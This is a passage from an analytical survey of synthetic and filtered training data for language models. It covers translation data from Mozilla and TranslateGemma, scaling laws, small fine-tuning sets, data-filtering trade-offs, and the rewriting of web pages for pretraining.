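The most practical trial comes from Mozilla, whose Firefox browser translates web pages with models of only 20 to 35 megabytes. Pavlov (2025), in *Machine Translation and data at Mozilla*, reports fine-tuning such models on NewsPaLM and on new datasets made in a similar way. NewsPaLM raised the COMET22 score of a German-English model trained on 50 million web pairs by 0.7 to 4 points. The gains were smaller for models trained on 600 million translations by a larger model. A million selected translations lowered the English-Russian score by 0.1 points and raised the English-Chinese score by 0.2 to 0.9, while 8 million raised the Chinese score by 0.5 to 2. These runs used different languages and different models to produce the translations, so the starting model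 may not be the only cause of the difference.

Pavlov found little benefit from going beyond eight candidates per sentence, which makes NewsPaLM's 512 look excessive for QE reranking. Selection also accounts for most of the cost. A million greedy English-Russian translations with Google's Gemma 3 model took 4 GPU-hours, compared with 106 for the best of 32 candidates. At the quoted price of $11 an hour, the greedy translations cost about $44 and the best-of-32 translations about $1,170.

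Even selected translations needed cleaning. Asked to translate "start of HTML document up to <body>" into Russian, Gemma wrote the HTML code instead, and QE reranking could not help if all 32 candidates made similar mistakes. According to Mozilla's guide *LLM generated data*, the developers usually discard 2 to 3 million of every 10 million segments for poor QE scores. Pavlov considered generating training data with language models useful, but "not quite a silver bullet just yet".

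### TranslateGemma

In January 2026 Google used a descendant of the NewsPaLM recipe to train TranslateGemma, a set of open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The Google Translate Research Team describes the training in the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). The models started as Gemma 3, which could already translate, so they needed much less data than a model trained from scratch. The team made at most 10,000 synthetic examples per language pair, a hundredth the size of NewsPaLM's sentence set.

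They chose source texts for which picking the best of many translations was likely to help most. For each language pair, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate a million web texts twice, once greedily and once by random sampling. They kept the texts for which the sampled translation beat the greedy one by the most on a reference-free version of MetricX. They then generated 128 translations of each remaining text with Gemini, kept the one that scored best on the same metric, and used Gemini again to filter out badly formatted translations. As in NewsPaLM, the examples included both sentences and passages of up to 512 tokens.

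For many languages with little data, the team used human translations instead. After fine-tuning the models on this mixture, they trained them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes translations and learns to produce more like those that score well. Several automatic scoring systems, including MetricX, provided the scores.

Across 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's average MetricX error fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and every pair improved. The team used MetricX both to select the data and to reward the model, so some of that gain may be bias. The COMET22 score, which they did not use in training, rose from 83.1 to 84.4.

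Professional translators then rated ten language pairs with MQM, an error score where lower is better. The 27-billion-parameter TranslateGemma scored better than Gemma 3 of the same size in seven pairs. For English-Marathi, the score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The two pairs with German as the target did not improve. In English-German, TranslateGemma scored 2.3 and Gemma 3 scored 2.2, although the MetricX error score had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19. Japanese-English got worse. Its score rose from 11.6 to 13.4 because the model mistranslated more names.

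The human ratings also cast doubt on the claim that a smaller TranslateGemma can beat a larger Gemma 3. Translators rated the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma worse than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in seven of the ten language pairs, better in two and equal in one, although it did better on the automatic metrics.

None of these results isolates the effect of the synthetic data. The team published no comparison with a model trained without it, or with one that skipped the later reinforcement learning on metric scores, so the gains could come from the Gemini translations, the human translations or the reinforcement learning.

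## When does better data beat more data?

Cutting NewsPaLM's selected sentences to a quarter hurt new translation models far more than models that could already translate. The data scaling law, a simple formula, helps explain why.

### The data scaling law

For a model of fixed size, loss usually falls along a curve as the amount of training data grows:

L(D) = E + B / D^b

D is the amount of training data, usually counted in tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. B is the gap between the loss and the floor when D is 1, and the exponent b sets how quickly that gap closes. With b = 0.3, ten times as much data halves the gap. Researchers find E, B and b by training models on different amounts of data and fitting a curve to the results, as Kang and colleagues did for web and synthetic text. The fuller version in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language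 Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) has another term, which shrinks as the model gets bigger. The short version includes that term in E, so a bigger model has a lower floor.

An invented example shows how the ranking of two corpora can change as the amount of data grows. A clean but narrow corpus has E = 2.4 and B = 0.6, while a noisy but broad one has E = 2.0 and B = 1.6. Both have b = 0.3, D is in billions of tokens, and the test covers a wide range of text.

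| Training tokens | Loss, clean and narrow | Loss, noisy and broad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.00 | 3.60 |
| 10 billion | 2.70 | 2.80 |
| 21 billion | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 100 billion | 2.55 | 2.40 |

A model learns more per token from the narrow corpus at first, because that corpus has less noise. But it lacks some of what the test covers, so no amount of it can bring the loss below 2.4. With the broad corpus, the loss reaches 2.4 at about 100 billion tokens and keeps falling. If the test covered only the narrow corpus's subject, the narrow corpus might give a lower loss at every size.

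Pretraining runs use trillions of tokens, far to the right of such a crossing, while fine-tuning sets are usually far to the left. A fine-tuned model also has a head start. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, use a version of the formula that allows for this:

L(D) = E + B / (P + D^b)

P stands for what the model already learned about the task in pretraining. If P is large, the loss starts close to the lowest value it can reach. The pretraining corpus already provided breadth, so the fine-tuning set doesn't have to.

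### How few examples does fine-tuning need?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for small fine-tuning sets. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They tended to prefer the model to one of the same size fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-generated examples.

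In tests on a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve the results, while filtering the answers for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

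The conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time. The first 100 mathematics examples fixed most of the formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added thousands more.

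Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) restated the hypothesis in a form that they could measure, in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a score of at least δ:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all in compressed form. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper limits. A program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, raised a 32-billion-parameter model from under 30% on GSM8K to 72.2%. One of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs barely improved on that. But a 3-billion-parameter model kept improving until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. A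 short program can be enough for a pretrained model to show much of its ability, but getting the best possible score may take a far longer one.

*LIMI* (2025) extends the claim that less is more to agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. It reports that 78 curated examples trained a better agent than 10,000 examples from another dataset. As with LIMA, pretraining had already made the model capable, so the result gives no reason to pretrain on a tiny corpus.

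### When filtered web pairs beat human translations

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025), a doctoral thesis, compared a small set of human-written translations with a larger set from the web. The human-written set had 89,000 translations from old WMT tests, and the web set had 1.4 million pairs that had passed a quality-estimation filter. Both were split evenly across six directions, into and out of English for German, Russian and Chinese. Testing language models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters in each direction on the WMT 2022 test gave 18 comparisons.

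The web data came out ahead in 15 of them, one of which was a tie to three decimal places. The gains were mostly out of English. For the smallest model, the English-Chinese COMET score rose from 0.797 with human data to 0.834 with web data, on a scale where 1 is best. Into English, the average gain was only 0.003, and the human data won three times. (The thesis describes the gains as larger into English, but its own scores show the opposite.)

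Stap suggests that subject matter made the difference. The human translations were all of news, while the web pairs covered many subjects, and the test mixed news with online shopping, social media and conversation. The learning curves fit this explanation. Scores with human data often peaked well before the full 89,000 examples, sometimes at 18,000, as would be expected if the translations were consistently good but narrow in subject. Scores with web data generally kept rising up to 1.4 million. But the web set was also 16 times as large, and separating the effect of subject from that of size would have required a comparison with 1.4 million news pairs.

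### What filtering costs

Filtering a web crawl trades quantity for quality. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, the more educational part of FineWeb, both use classifiers that remove about 90% of the text. DCLM keeps only 1% to 2% of the raw crawl, which includes pages in other languages. Much of what remains in both datasets is near-duplicates. DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens contain about 1 trillion unique ones, and FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion contain 0.2 trillion. Training on DCLM alone for 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 3.1 models, would mean going through the unique text about 15 times.

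Muennighoff and colleagues measured what such repetition costs by training about 400 models, some for hundreds of epochs, or passes over the same data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Beyond that, each further pass was worth less. Their formula replaces D in the scaling law with the amount of new text that would be equally useful:

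D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes over a dataset are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. By this formula, the 15 passes over DCLM would be worth about 10 trillion new tokens, a third fewer than the developer processed. In practice, very heavy repetition can make a model worse. Some models' losses began to rise partway through training.

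Su and colleagues tried to keep more text without losing quality. They combined three classifiers that each favoured different pages, and dropped some of the usual rule-based filters for pages the classifiers liked. This gave them 4.4 trillion unique tokens of web text, and a model wrote another 1.9 trillion tokens from the web pages. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The full dataset had four times as much unique web text as DCLM but scored about the same, 53.0 against 53.4. A strict selection of the best web pages and synthetic questions was clearly better for a run this short, scoring 59.0.

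A model trained for 15 trillion tokens, using a weighted version of the whole dataset, scored 70.3, against 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over ten tests, its lead was only half a point. Meta used different data throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having more unique text.

### The best filter depends on the compute budget

If good data becomes less useful with repetition, longer training should favour a looser filter. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* for models that match images with captions. They tested a popular filter that keeps the best 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond 450 million examples, the unfiltered data worked better. By then, a model trained on the filtered data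 had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for a model trained on the unfiltered data.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar shift in language models that never saw the same data twice, so repetition isn't the only reason for it. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. In curves fitted to the results, the strictest filter did best at about 10²⁰ FLOPs (the basic arithmetic operations used in training), the 10% filter at around 10²², and the 30% filter beyond 10²³. The best share to keep doubled with roughly every 16-fold increase in compute. It grew much more slowly when the model's size stayed the same and only the training run got longer, which suggests that bigger models are better at learning from noisy text.

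*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on 670 million tokens drawn at random from Common Crawl with training on what was left after each of five filters. With enough passes over the data, unfiltered text gave the lowest loss for models of 330 million parameters or more. A 15-million-parameter model did better with most of the filters, however long it trained. Larger models also benefited from extra web pages whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together.

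The small scale of these experiments favours unfiltered text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which the models had to read repeatedly. A developer filtering the whole crawl would have far more good text to use before repeating any. Mohri and colleagues allowed for this by repeating the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolating. They estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on the text kept by one fairly loose filter at around 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important until training runs reach that size.

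Other work from 2026 finds that strict filters still help at ordinary training budgets. In German, where less text is available, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that several passes over a small, high-quality selection consistently beat one pass over a larger, less filtered one. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) shows that the advantage of a stricter filter can end as training continues. With a small pool of text, keeping roughly the top 10% overtook keeping the top 5% after about 5 billion training tokens. With five times as much text to choose from, this happened at about 14 billion tokens, and with ten times as much, the stricter filter led throughout. Both studies fit the finding that repeating data a few times does little harm.

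### How far can synthetic mathematics scale?

A model can write new examples instead of repeating old ones, but these can also become repetitive. Qin and colleagues designed SynthLLM to avoid this when generating mathematics problems. They picked about 520,000 mathematical web pages from FineWeb-Edu and had a large Mistral model write questions from them in three ways:

- The simplest method copied any questions already on a page and added new ones inspired by it.
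- The next listed the page's topics and concepts, then combined some of them at random into a question.
- The most elaborate method connected concepts from different pages. It linked any two that appeared on the same page, followed these links at random to collect a set, and found the two pages that best matched it. The model then wrote a question from the concepts and both pages.

A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, wrote the answers, which nobody checked. This produced 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on all of them, student models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solved 37.4%, 60.0% and 71.3% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. Curves fitted to results from smaller amounts of data had accurately predicted the scores of the two larger models.

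No student model had levelled off in the tests, and the largest still gained 5.2 points between 3.2 and 7.4 million examples. The paper's widely quoted limits come from extending the curves beyond the tested range. On the extended curves, gains slow after about 300 billion tokens, which is already 67 times the largest amount tested. The 8-billion-parameter student nears its best score at 1 trillion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter student at 4 trillion. The smaller student also overtakes the larger one, scoring 83.1% against 82.6% at 1 trillion tokens. That is hard to believe of two models from the same family, and suggests that the curves are unreliable this far beyond the tested range.

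The evidence on variety is firmer because the team measured it directly. From 2,000 pages, they generated up to 300,000 questions with each of several methods. Rewording existing questions, or rewriting them from the viewpoint of different invented people, soon stopped helping, while recombining concepts kept raising scores up to the full 300,000.

Breadth also mattered in a comparison with OpenMathInstruct-2, a synthetic dataset of 14 million examples built from the training problems of MATH and GSM8K. A student model trained on 3.2 million SynthLLM examples scored slightly lower on those two tests than one trained on OpenMathInstruct-2, but higher on the other four, including 44.3% against 39.2% on college mathematics. Different teacher models generated the two datasets, which may account for some of the difference. None of these students trained on a comparable set of human-written problems,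 so the results show that synthetic data scales but don't show whether it beats natural data.

### What decides the trade

Better data beats more data most easily when the task is narrow. In the experiments on matching pretraining data to benchmarks, a model trained on pages resembling PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, scored 82.6 on PIQA but only 27.0 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. A model trained on pages chosen to match ten benchmarks together scored 81.3 on PIQA and 48.9 on MMLU. Even ten benchmarks were too narrow a target for a general model. In a longer run, a model trained this way led on those ten but averaged 44.2 on 39 other tests, while a model trained with DCLM's filter averaged 46.3. A developer who wants a general model therefore has to accept some text that looks poor by any one standard.

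The training budget limits how strict the filter can be. Dividing the planned number of training tokens by the number of unique tokens left after filtering gives the number of passes over the data. Up to about four passes, the repetition caused by a strict filter does little harm. Well beyond that, looser filtering becomes more attractive, especially for a large model that can learn from noisy text.

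Synthetic data could add good text that the model hasn't already seen. Mohri and colleagues point out that if it works like extra high-quality data, developers would need even more compute before they got better results by dropping their filters. That depends on whether a model can produce text that is new enough to help more than repeating the existing text.

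## Does rewriting web pages make them better pretraining text?

A developer who runs short of good web text can have a model rewrite the pages already collected. The model needs much less knowledge for this than for writing textbooks from scratch. Training on rewritten pages usually produces a better model than training on the originals. Rewritten pages don't always beat the best web text, though, and some of the gain may come from their resembling the tests more closely.

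### How a page becomes training text

A web page might contain the line "Harbour ferry!! 6 crossings daily Apr–Oct, holds 240 ppl, BOOK NOW". A model prompted to rewrite it as questions and answers might write, "How many times a day does the harbour ferry cross in summer? Six times." A model prompted to rewrite it as a maths problem might write, "A ferry holds 240 passengers and makes 6 crossings a day. How many passengers can it carry in a week? It can carry 240 × 6 = 1,440 a day, and 1,440 × 7 = 10,080 a week." Both versions drop the advertising and the abbreviations. The question and answer also omits the ferry's capacity, while the maths problem omits the months and adds a calculation that was not on the page.

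To build Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues split pages into passages before rewriting them, because their generator, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, left out more detail as the text got longer. For low-quality pages, they prompted the model to paraphrase the text in the style of Wikipedia, to remove errors and clutter. For high-quality pages, they used that prompt and four others, which told the model to write varied questions and answers, a condensed passage, a textbook-like account of the facts, and a list of key points. A program then deleted unfinished outputs, outputs shorter than 50 tokens, and stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version". It also attached the questions and answers to the end of the passage they came from. Finally, the team mixed the rewritten text with original pages.

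Niklaus and colleagues did not check whether the rewrites were faithful to the originals, and some contain errors. One of their published samples is a tutorial about Paul Revere Williams, an architect who died in 1980. It lists the comedian Ellen DeGeneres among his clients, perhaps because she later owned one of his houses. Another sample has a table of his clients followed by a question, and the answer includes a name that isn't in the table.

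### From WRAP to BeyondWeb

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced WRAP, a method that later work followed. They had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite passages of up to 300 tokens from C4, a noisy web corpus, and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal parts original and rewritten text. The model trained with question-and-answer rewrites averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.4% for a model trained on the same web text alone. Training on twice as much web text did not improve on the 47.4%.

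The researchers estimate that WRAP made pretraining about three times faster. That estimate excludes the computing time needed to produce the rewrites, which was about 25,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 6,000 to train one such model. But a developer can reuse the rewrites for many models.

Maini and colleagues credit the gains partly to cleaner text and partly to a style closer to that of the tests. They also conclude that rewriting cannot give a model new knowledge. Their largest gain, from 34.1% to 40.6% on TruthfulQA, doesn't quite fit that conclusion. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and they suggest that the generator may correct misconceptions as it rewrites, which would add knowledge. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024) replicated the C4 results and extended the method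 to German, Italian and Spanish.

Nemotron-CC used rewriting on a much larger scale. Its strictest selection beat DCLM, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the web pages were different too. Two other comparisons, again with 8-billion-parameter models, come closer to isolating it.

- Replacing low-quality pages with Wikipedia-style rewrites raised the average on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, although MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1.
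- One model read the high-quality pages eight times. Another read them four times, with rewrites in place of the other four passes. The rewrites raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7 and left MMLU almost unchanged, at 53.6 against 53.4.

New wording was therefore worth more than further repetition, but not by much.

The largest reported gains come from BeyondWeb, which Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. Pratyush Maini was also the first author of the WRAP paper. The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores across 14 tests. Each synthetic mixture was 40% synthetic text and 60% text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus.

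| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 56.6% |
| With WRAP-style questions and answers | 58.4% |
| With Nemotron-CC's rewrites of high-quality pages | 61.1% |
| With BeyondWeb | 63.7% |

The BeyondWeb model matched RedPajama's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times sooner.

The researchers work for DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Their paper describes BeyondWeb's prompts only in general terms, and the company has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot check the result. The comparison also favours BeyondWeb, because its rewrites came from a carefully selected part of DCLM, while the WRAP-style rewrites came from RedPajama. Better source pages may explain part of BeyondWeb's lead. The paper reports no results for a model trained on those DCLM pages in their original form.

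### Which formats work best?

Niklaus and colleagues compared 12 rewriting prompts under the same conditions. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model rewrote the more educational pages of FineWeb. They then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on equal parts of rewritten text and original pages from the same collection. Each trained model's score is its average over 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning, language understanding, maths and tables.

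| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| *DCLM, not rewritten* | 13.77 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Guided rewriting (REWIRE) | 13.72 |
| Condensed passages (Nemotron-CC) | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia style (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
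| Lists of key points (Nemotron-CC) | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| *Source pages, not rewritten* | 11.82 |
| Textbook-like passages (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |

The researchers' own four formats and Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer format beat DCLM, the best web corpus in the study. All five change the page's structure, while most of the prompts that fell below DCLM restate the page in ordinary prose. But 11 of the 12 prompts produced better training text than the original pages, so almost any of them would have helped a developer who had no corpus as good as DCLM. The choice of prompt mattered more than the size of the model that rewrote the pages.

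The continuation and summary prompts come from the BeyondWeb paper, where they were simple baselines. BeyondWeb's own rewrites beat both by about four points in that paper, so the table doesn't show how BeyondWeb would have ranked.

Niklaus and colleagues kept their four formats for FinePhrase, the dataset they released, but switched the generator to SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Tables scored highest with this generator, at 17.18.

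### Can rewriting rescue poor pages?

The researchers also had the generator turn FineWeb's least educational pages into tutorials. When these tutorials replaced half of the high-quality text, the student's score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. That was still below DCLM's score and the 14.30 for tutorials made from good pages. Source quality hardly mattered for FAQs, where the student scored 14.39 with poor pages as the source and 14.45 with good ones.

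Some of this gain could come from variety instead of rewriting. Even before rewriting, training on the poor pages gave higher HellaSwag and PIQA scores than training on the educational ones, perhaps because the poor pages cover more of everyday life. Training a student on good pages mixed with unrewritten poor ones would have separated the two causes.

The DatologyAI team ran that comparison with text from RedPajama, using 1-billion-parameter models and 20 billion tokens. A model that read only high-quality pages, twice each, averaged 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with ordinary pages gave 45.6%, and rewriting those ordinary pages first gave 48.6%. Rewriting the high-quality pages gave 49.2%. In this experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from rewriting, though rewriting high-quality pages worked slightly better than rewriting ordinary ones.

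Niklaus and colleagues got less encouraging results on other corpora. Each row below compares a student trained on the unmodified corpus with one trained on an equal mix of that corpus and tutorials made from it. Cosmopedia is a collection of model-written textbooks, blog posts and stories.

| Corpus | Unchanged | Half tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, more educational pages | 11.82 | 14.30 |
| FineWeb, least educational pages | 8.83 | 9.63 |
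| Cosmopedia | 10.33 | 10.36 |
| DCLM | 13.77 | 13.69 |

The tutorials helped a great deal with the educational pages but not at all with DCLM, perhaps because they supply something that DCLM already has and the educational pages lack. The researchers ran this test only with tutorials, the weakest of their four formats, so maths problems or tables made from DCLM might still have improved on it.

### Why did the more obedient generator produce worse data?

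Among generators of about the same size, SmolLM2 produced the best training text. Models trained on its text averaged 16.55 across the four formats, compared with 14.49 for models trained on Qwen 3's. But Qwen 3 followed the instructions far better. In 1,000 outputs from the maths prompt, Qwen 3 wrote a separate problem and solution every time, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. In a larger sample of 10,000, 23% of SmolLM2's outputs contained no digits, and 57.3% of its equations were correct, compared with 78.9% for Qwen 3. For the page about Paul Revere Williams, SmolLM2 wrote a question about who he was instead of a maths problem, and gave a short biography as the solution.

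Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call template collapse, in which a generator follows one format so strictly that its outputs become repetitive. In the larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. Its outputs had only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2's. A student model trained on thousands of examples with the same template learns less from each new one.

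This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between consistent formatting and the students' scores was only −0.29, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Falcon 3's outputs had just 476 different openings, and its students had the second-best average score, 15.54. Gemma 3's outputs had 1,857, and its students averaged 14.72. SmolLM2's developers had also trained it on rewriting tasks, which may have made it better at rewriting web pages. A direct test would use one generator and vary only how uniform its outputs are.

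The DatologyAI team also found that, in longer training runs, WRAP-style questions and answers helped early on, but their lead over plain web text then levelled off, while the lead of BeyondWeb's more varied rewrites kept growing. BeyondWeb also started from better pages, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Better text, or text that looks more like the tests?

Niklaus and colleagues' benchmark scores show where the rewrites helped. ARC is a set of school science questions, and the last row is a plain average of the 11 benchmarks other than SQuAD.

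| Benchmark | Source pages | DCLM | Maths | Tables | FAQs | Tutorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 34.54 | 42.56 | 53.81 | 47.37 | 50.20 | 45.49 |
| ARC | 17.31 | 15.26 | 20.73 | 22.76 | 21.57 | 21.34 |
| GSM8K | 10.85 | 10.87 | 12.36 | 11.24 | 10.85 | 10.54 |
| HellaSwag | 7.51 | 9.25 | 7.68 | 7.38 | 7.70 | 7.71 |
| PIQA | 5.73 | 7.42 | 6.11 | 5.94 | 6.09 | 6.07 |
| All except SQuAD | 9.1 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

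The maths problems improved reading comprehension scores far more than maths scores. SQuAD tests the model with questions about a passage, and the two formats made mostly of questions and answers gained the most on it. Without SQuAD, the FAQs no longer beat DCLM, and the lead of the other three formats shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Practice with the test's question-and-answer format probably explains a good part of the lead over DCLM.

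All four formats trail DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA. Most of that gap existed before rewriting, since the source pages also scored well below DCLM on both tests. But rewriting lowered HellaSwag scores further. Students trained on rewrites without the original pages scored between 6.05 and 6.99, compared with 7.51 for the source pages.

The same trade-off appears in the DatologyAI team's 8-billion-parameter models. Adding WRAP-style questions and answers to RedPajama raised the score on a middle-school reading test from 47.7% to 54.5%, but lowered HellaSwag from 65.7% to 64.3% and PIQA from 76.3% to 75.5%. Maini and colleagues had found in 2024 that no single style worked best for predicting every kind of text. If they could have picked the best style for each kind, perplexity would have fallen by a further 16%.

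Format doesn't explain all of the gains, however. Tutorials needn't contain questions, yet they raised the SQuAD score by 11 points over the source pages. Even condensed passages raised ARC from 17.31 to 20.28. The DatologyAI team also tested the effect of style using only natural text. When they increased the share of question forums, FAQs, customer support and audio transcripts in RedPajama from under 4% to 50%, the average score rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%. Their rewrites gave much larger gains at the same model size and token budget. But a customer support exchange only roughly resembles a passage followed by a question, so this test may understate the effect of format.

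#### Leaked questions and lucky runs

Test questions that had leaked into the training text could also raise the scores. Niklaus and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of ten words with any benchmark item. They found an average of 735 such documents per billion tokens in the rewrites and 841 in the source pages, so rewriting had not added copied questions. But DCLM had 365, about half as many as the rewrites that beat it. More than 80% of the matches involved MMLU, HellaSwag or a test about Wikipedia tables, so copying is unlikely to have caused the SQuAD gains.

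The search would miss any test question that the generator had reworded, and the generator is used to reword text. It also cannot show whether the generator had been trained on benchmark questions and included information from them in the rewritten text.

To test whether the gains were luck, the researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. Adding SmolLM2's tables to the educational pages raised the average score by 4.71 to 5.23 points, while the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.49, so the gain over the source pages is very unlikely to be luck. The runs did not include DCLM, so they are weaker evidence for the smaller leads over it. The tutorials' lead of 0.53 points could be largely chance.

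#### Rewriting without changing the format

If rewrites helped only by imitating tests, a rewrite that kept the page's original form should bring little benefit. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained small generators to make exactly this kind of rewrite. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of

r = 3 × (Q(new) − Q(old)) + m + s + l.

Q is a quality score from another model. The term m is 1 if the rewrite's meaning is close to the original's, s is 1 if the structure is the same, and l is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long. Each is 0 otherwise. So a forum post should still look like a forum post, with better writing and less clutter. In a sample of 30,000 pages, the rewrites preserved about 95% of the original key points.

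The pages came from an early version of DCLM, before its quality classifier removed most of them. Yu and Xiong trained students either on the best original pages or on an equal mix of the best original pages and the best rewrites. They averaged each student's scores on 22 tests, using a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Student size | Original pages | With WRAP's Wikipedia style | With RePro |
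|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 19.0 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.6 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| 2.8 billion | 35.4 | 34.0 | 36.7 |

Models trained with RePro's rewrites also did better on commonsense reasoning, where the largest model's score rose from 41.5 to 43.7. The models trained only on original pages repeated them more often, but they made only about four passes over the data, which should have done little harm.

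Yu and Xiong also tried Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer prompt with a generator much larger than RePro's, which has 4 billion parameters. A 400-million-parameter student trained on the output scored higher on reading comprehension and world knowledge than one trained on RePro's rewrites, but lower overall (20.8 against 21.7). The questions and answers helped most on tests that resemble them, whereas rewrites that kept the original form helped on a wider range of tests.

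Even these rewrites may still somewhat resemble the tests. Yu and Xiong chose the best ones with DCLM's quality classifier, which, according to Su and colleagues, was trained on instruction data and popular Reddit answers as examples of good text. It may therefore give higher scores to pages that read like answers. The gain also fell from 2.8 points for the smallest student to 1.3 for the largest, although it grew to 1.7 when the largest student trained for 50% longer.

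## Can text written from scratch replace the web, and how much natural text should stay?

If a model could write good training text from scratch, developers could cover any subject without first finding pages about it. But the model would have to get the facts right by itself and avoid writing the same lesson thousands of times. So far, models trained on such text have learned coding and reasoning well but facts poorly, and mixing it with natural text has usually worked better than using it alone.

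### How does a model write a textbook?

Textbook-style data became well known with phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python code. To train it, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of programming textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions (*Textbooks Are All You Need*). They warn that repeatedly asking a model for a coding textbook produces the same concepts and examples with minor changes, even if the instructions vary a little. So they specified a topic and an audience for each textbook, and a function name for each exercise. They kept some details of the method private for commercial reasons.

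Later prompts specify more of the content. A template in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data and its Impact* (2024) gives the generator a topic, subtopics, keywords and a list of possible readers. The generator picks the most suitable reader, writes three to five increasingly detailed passages, and ends with a multiple-choice question about the hardest ideas.

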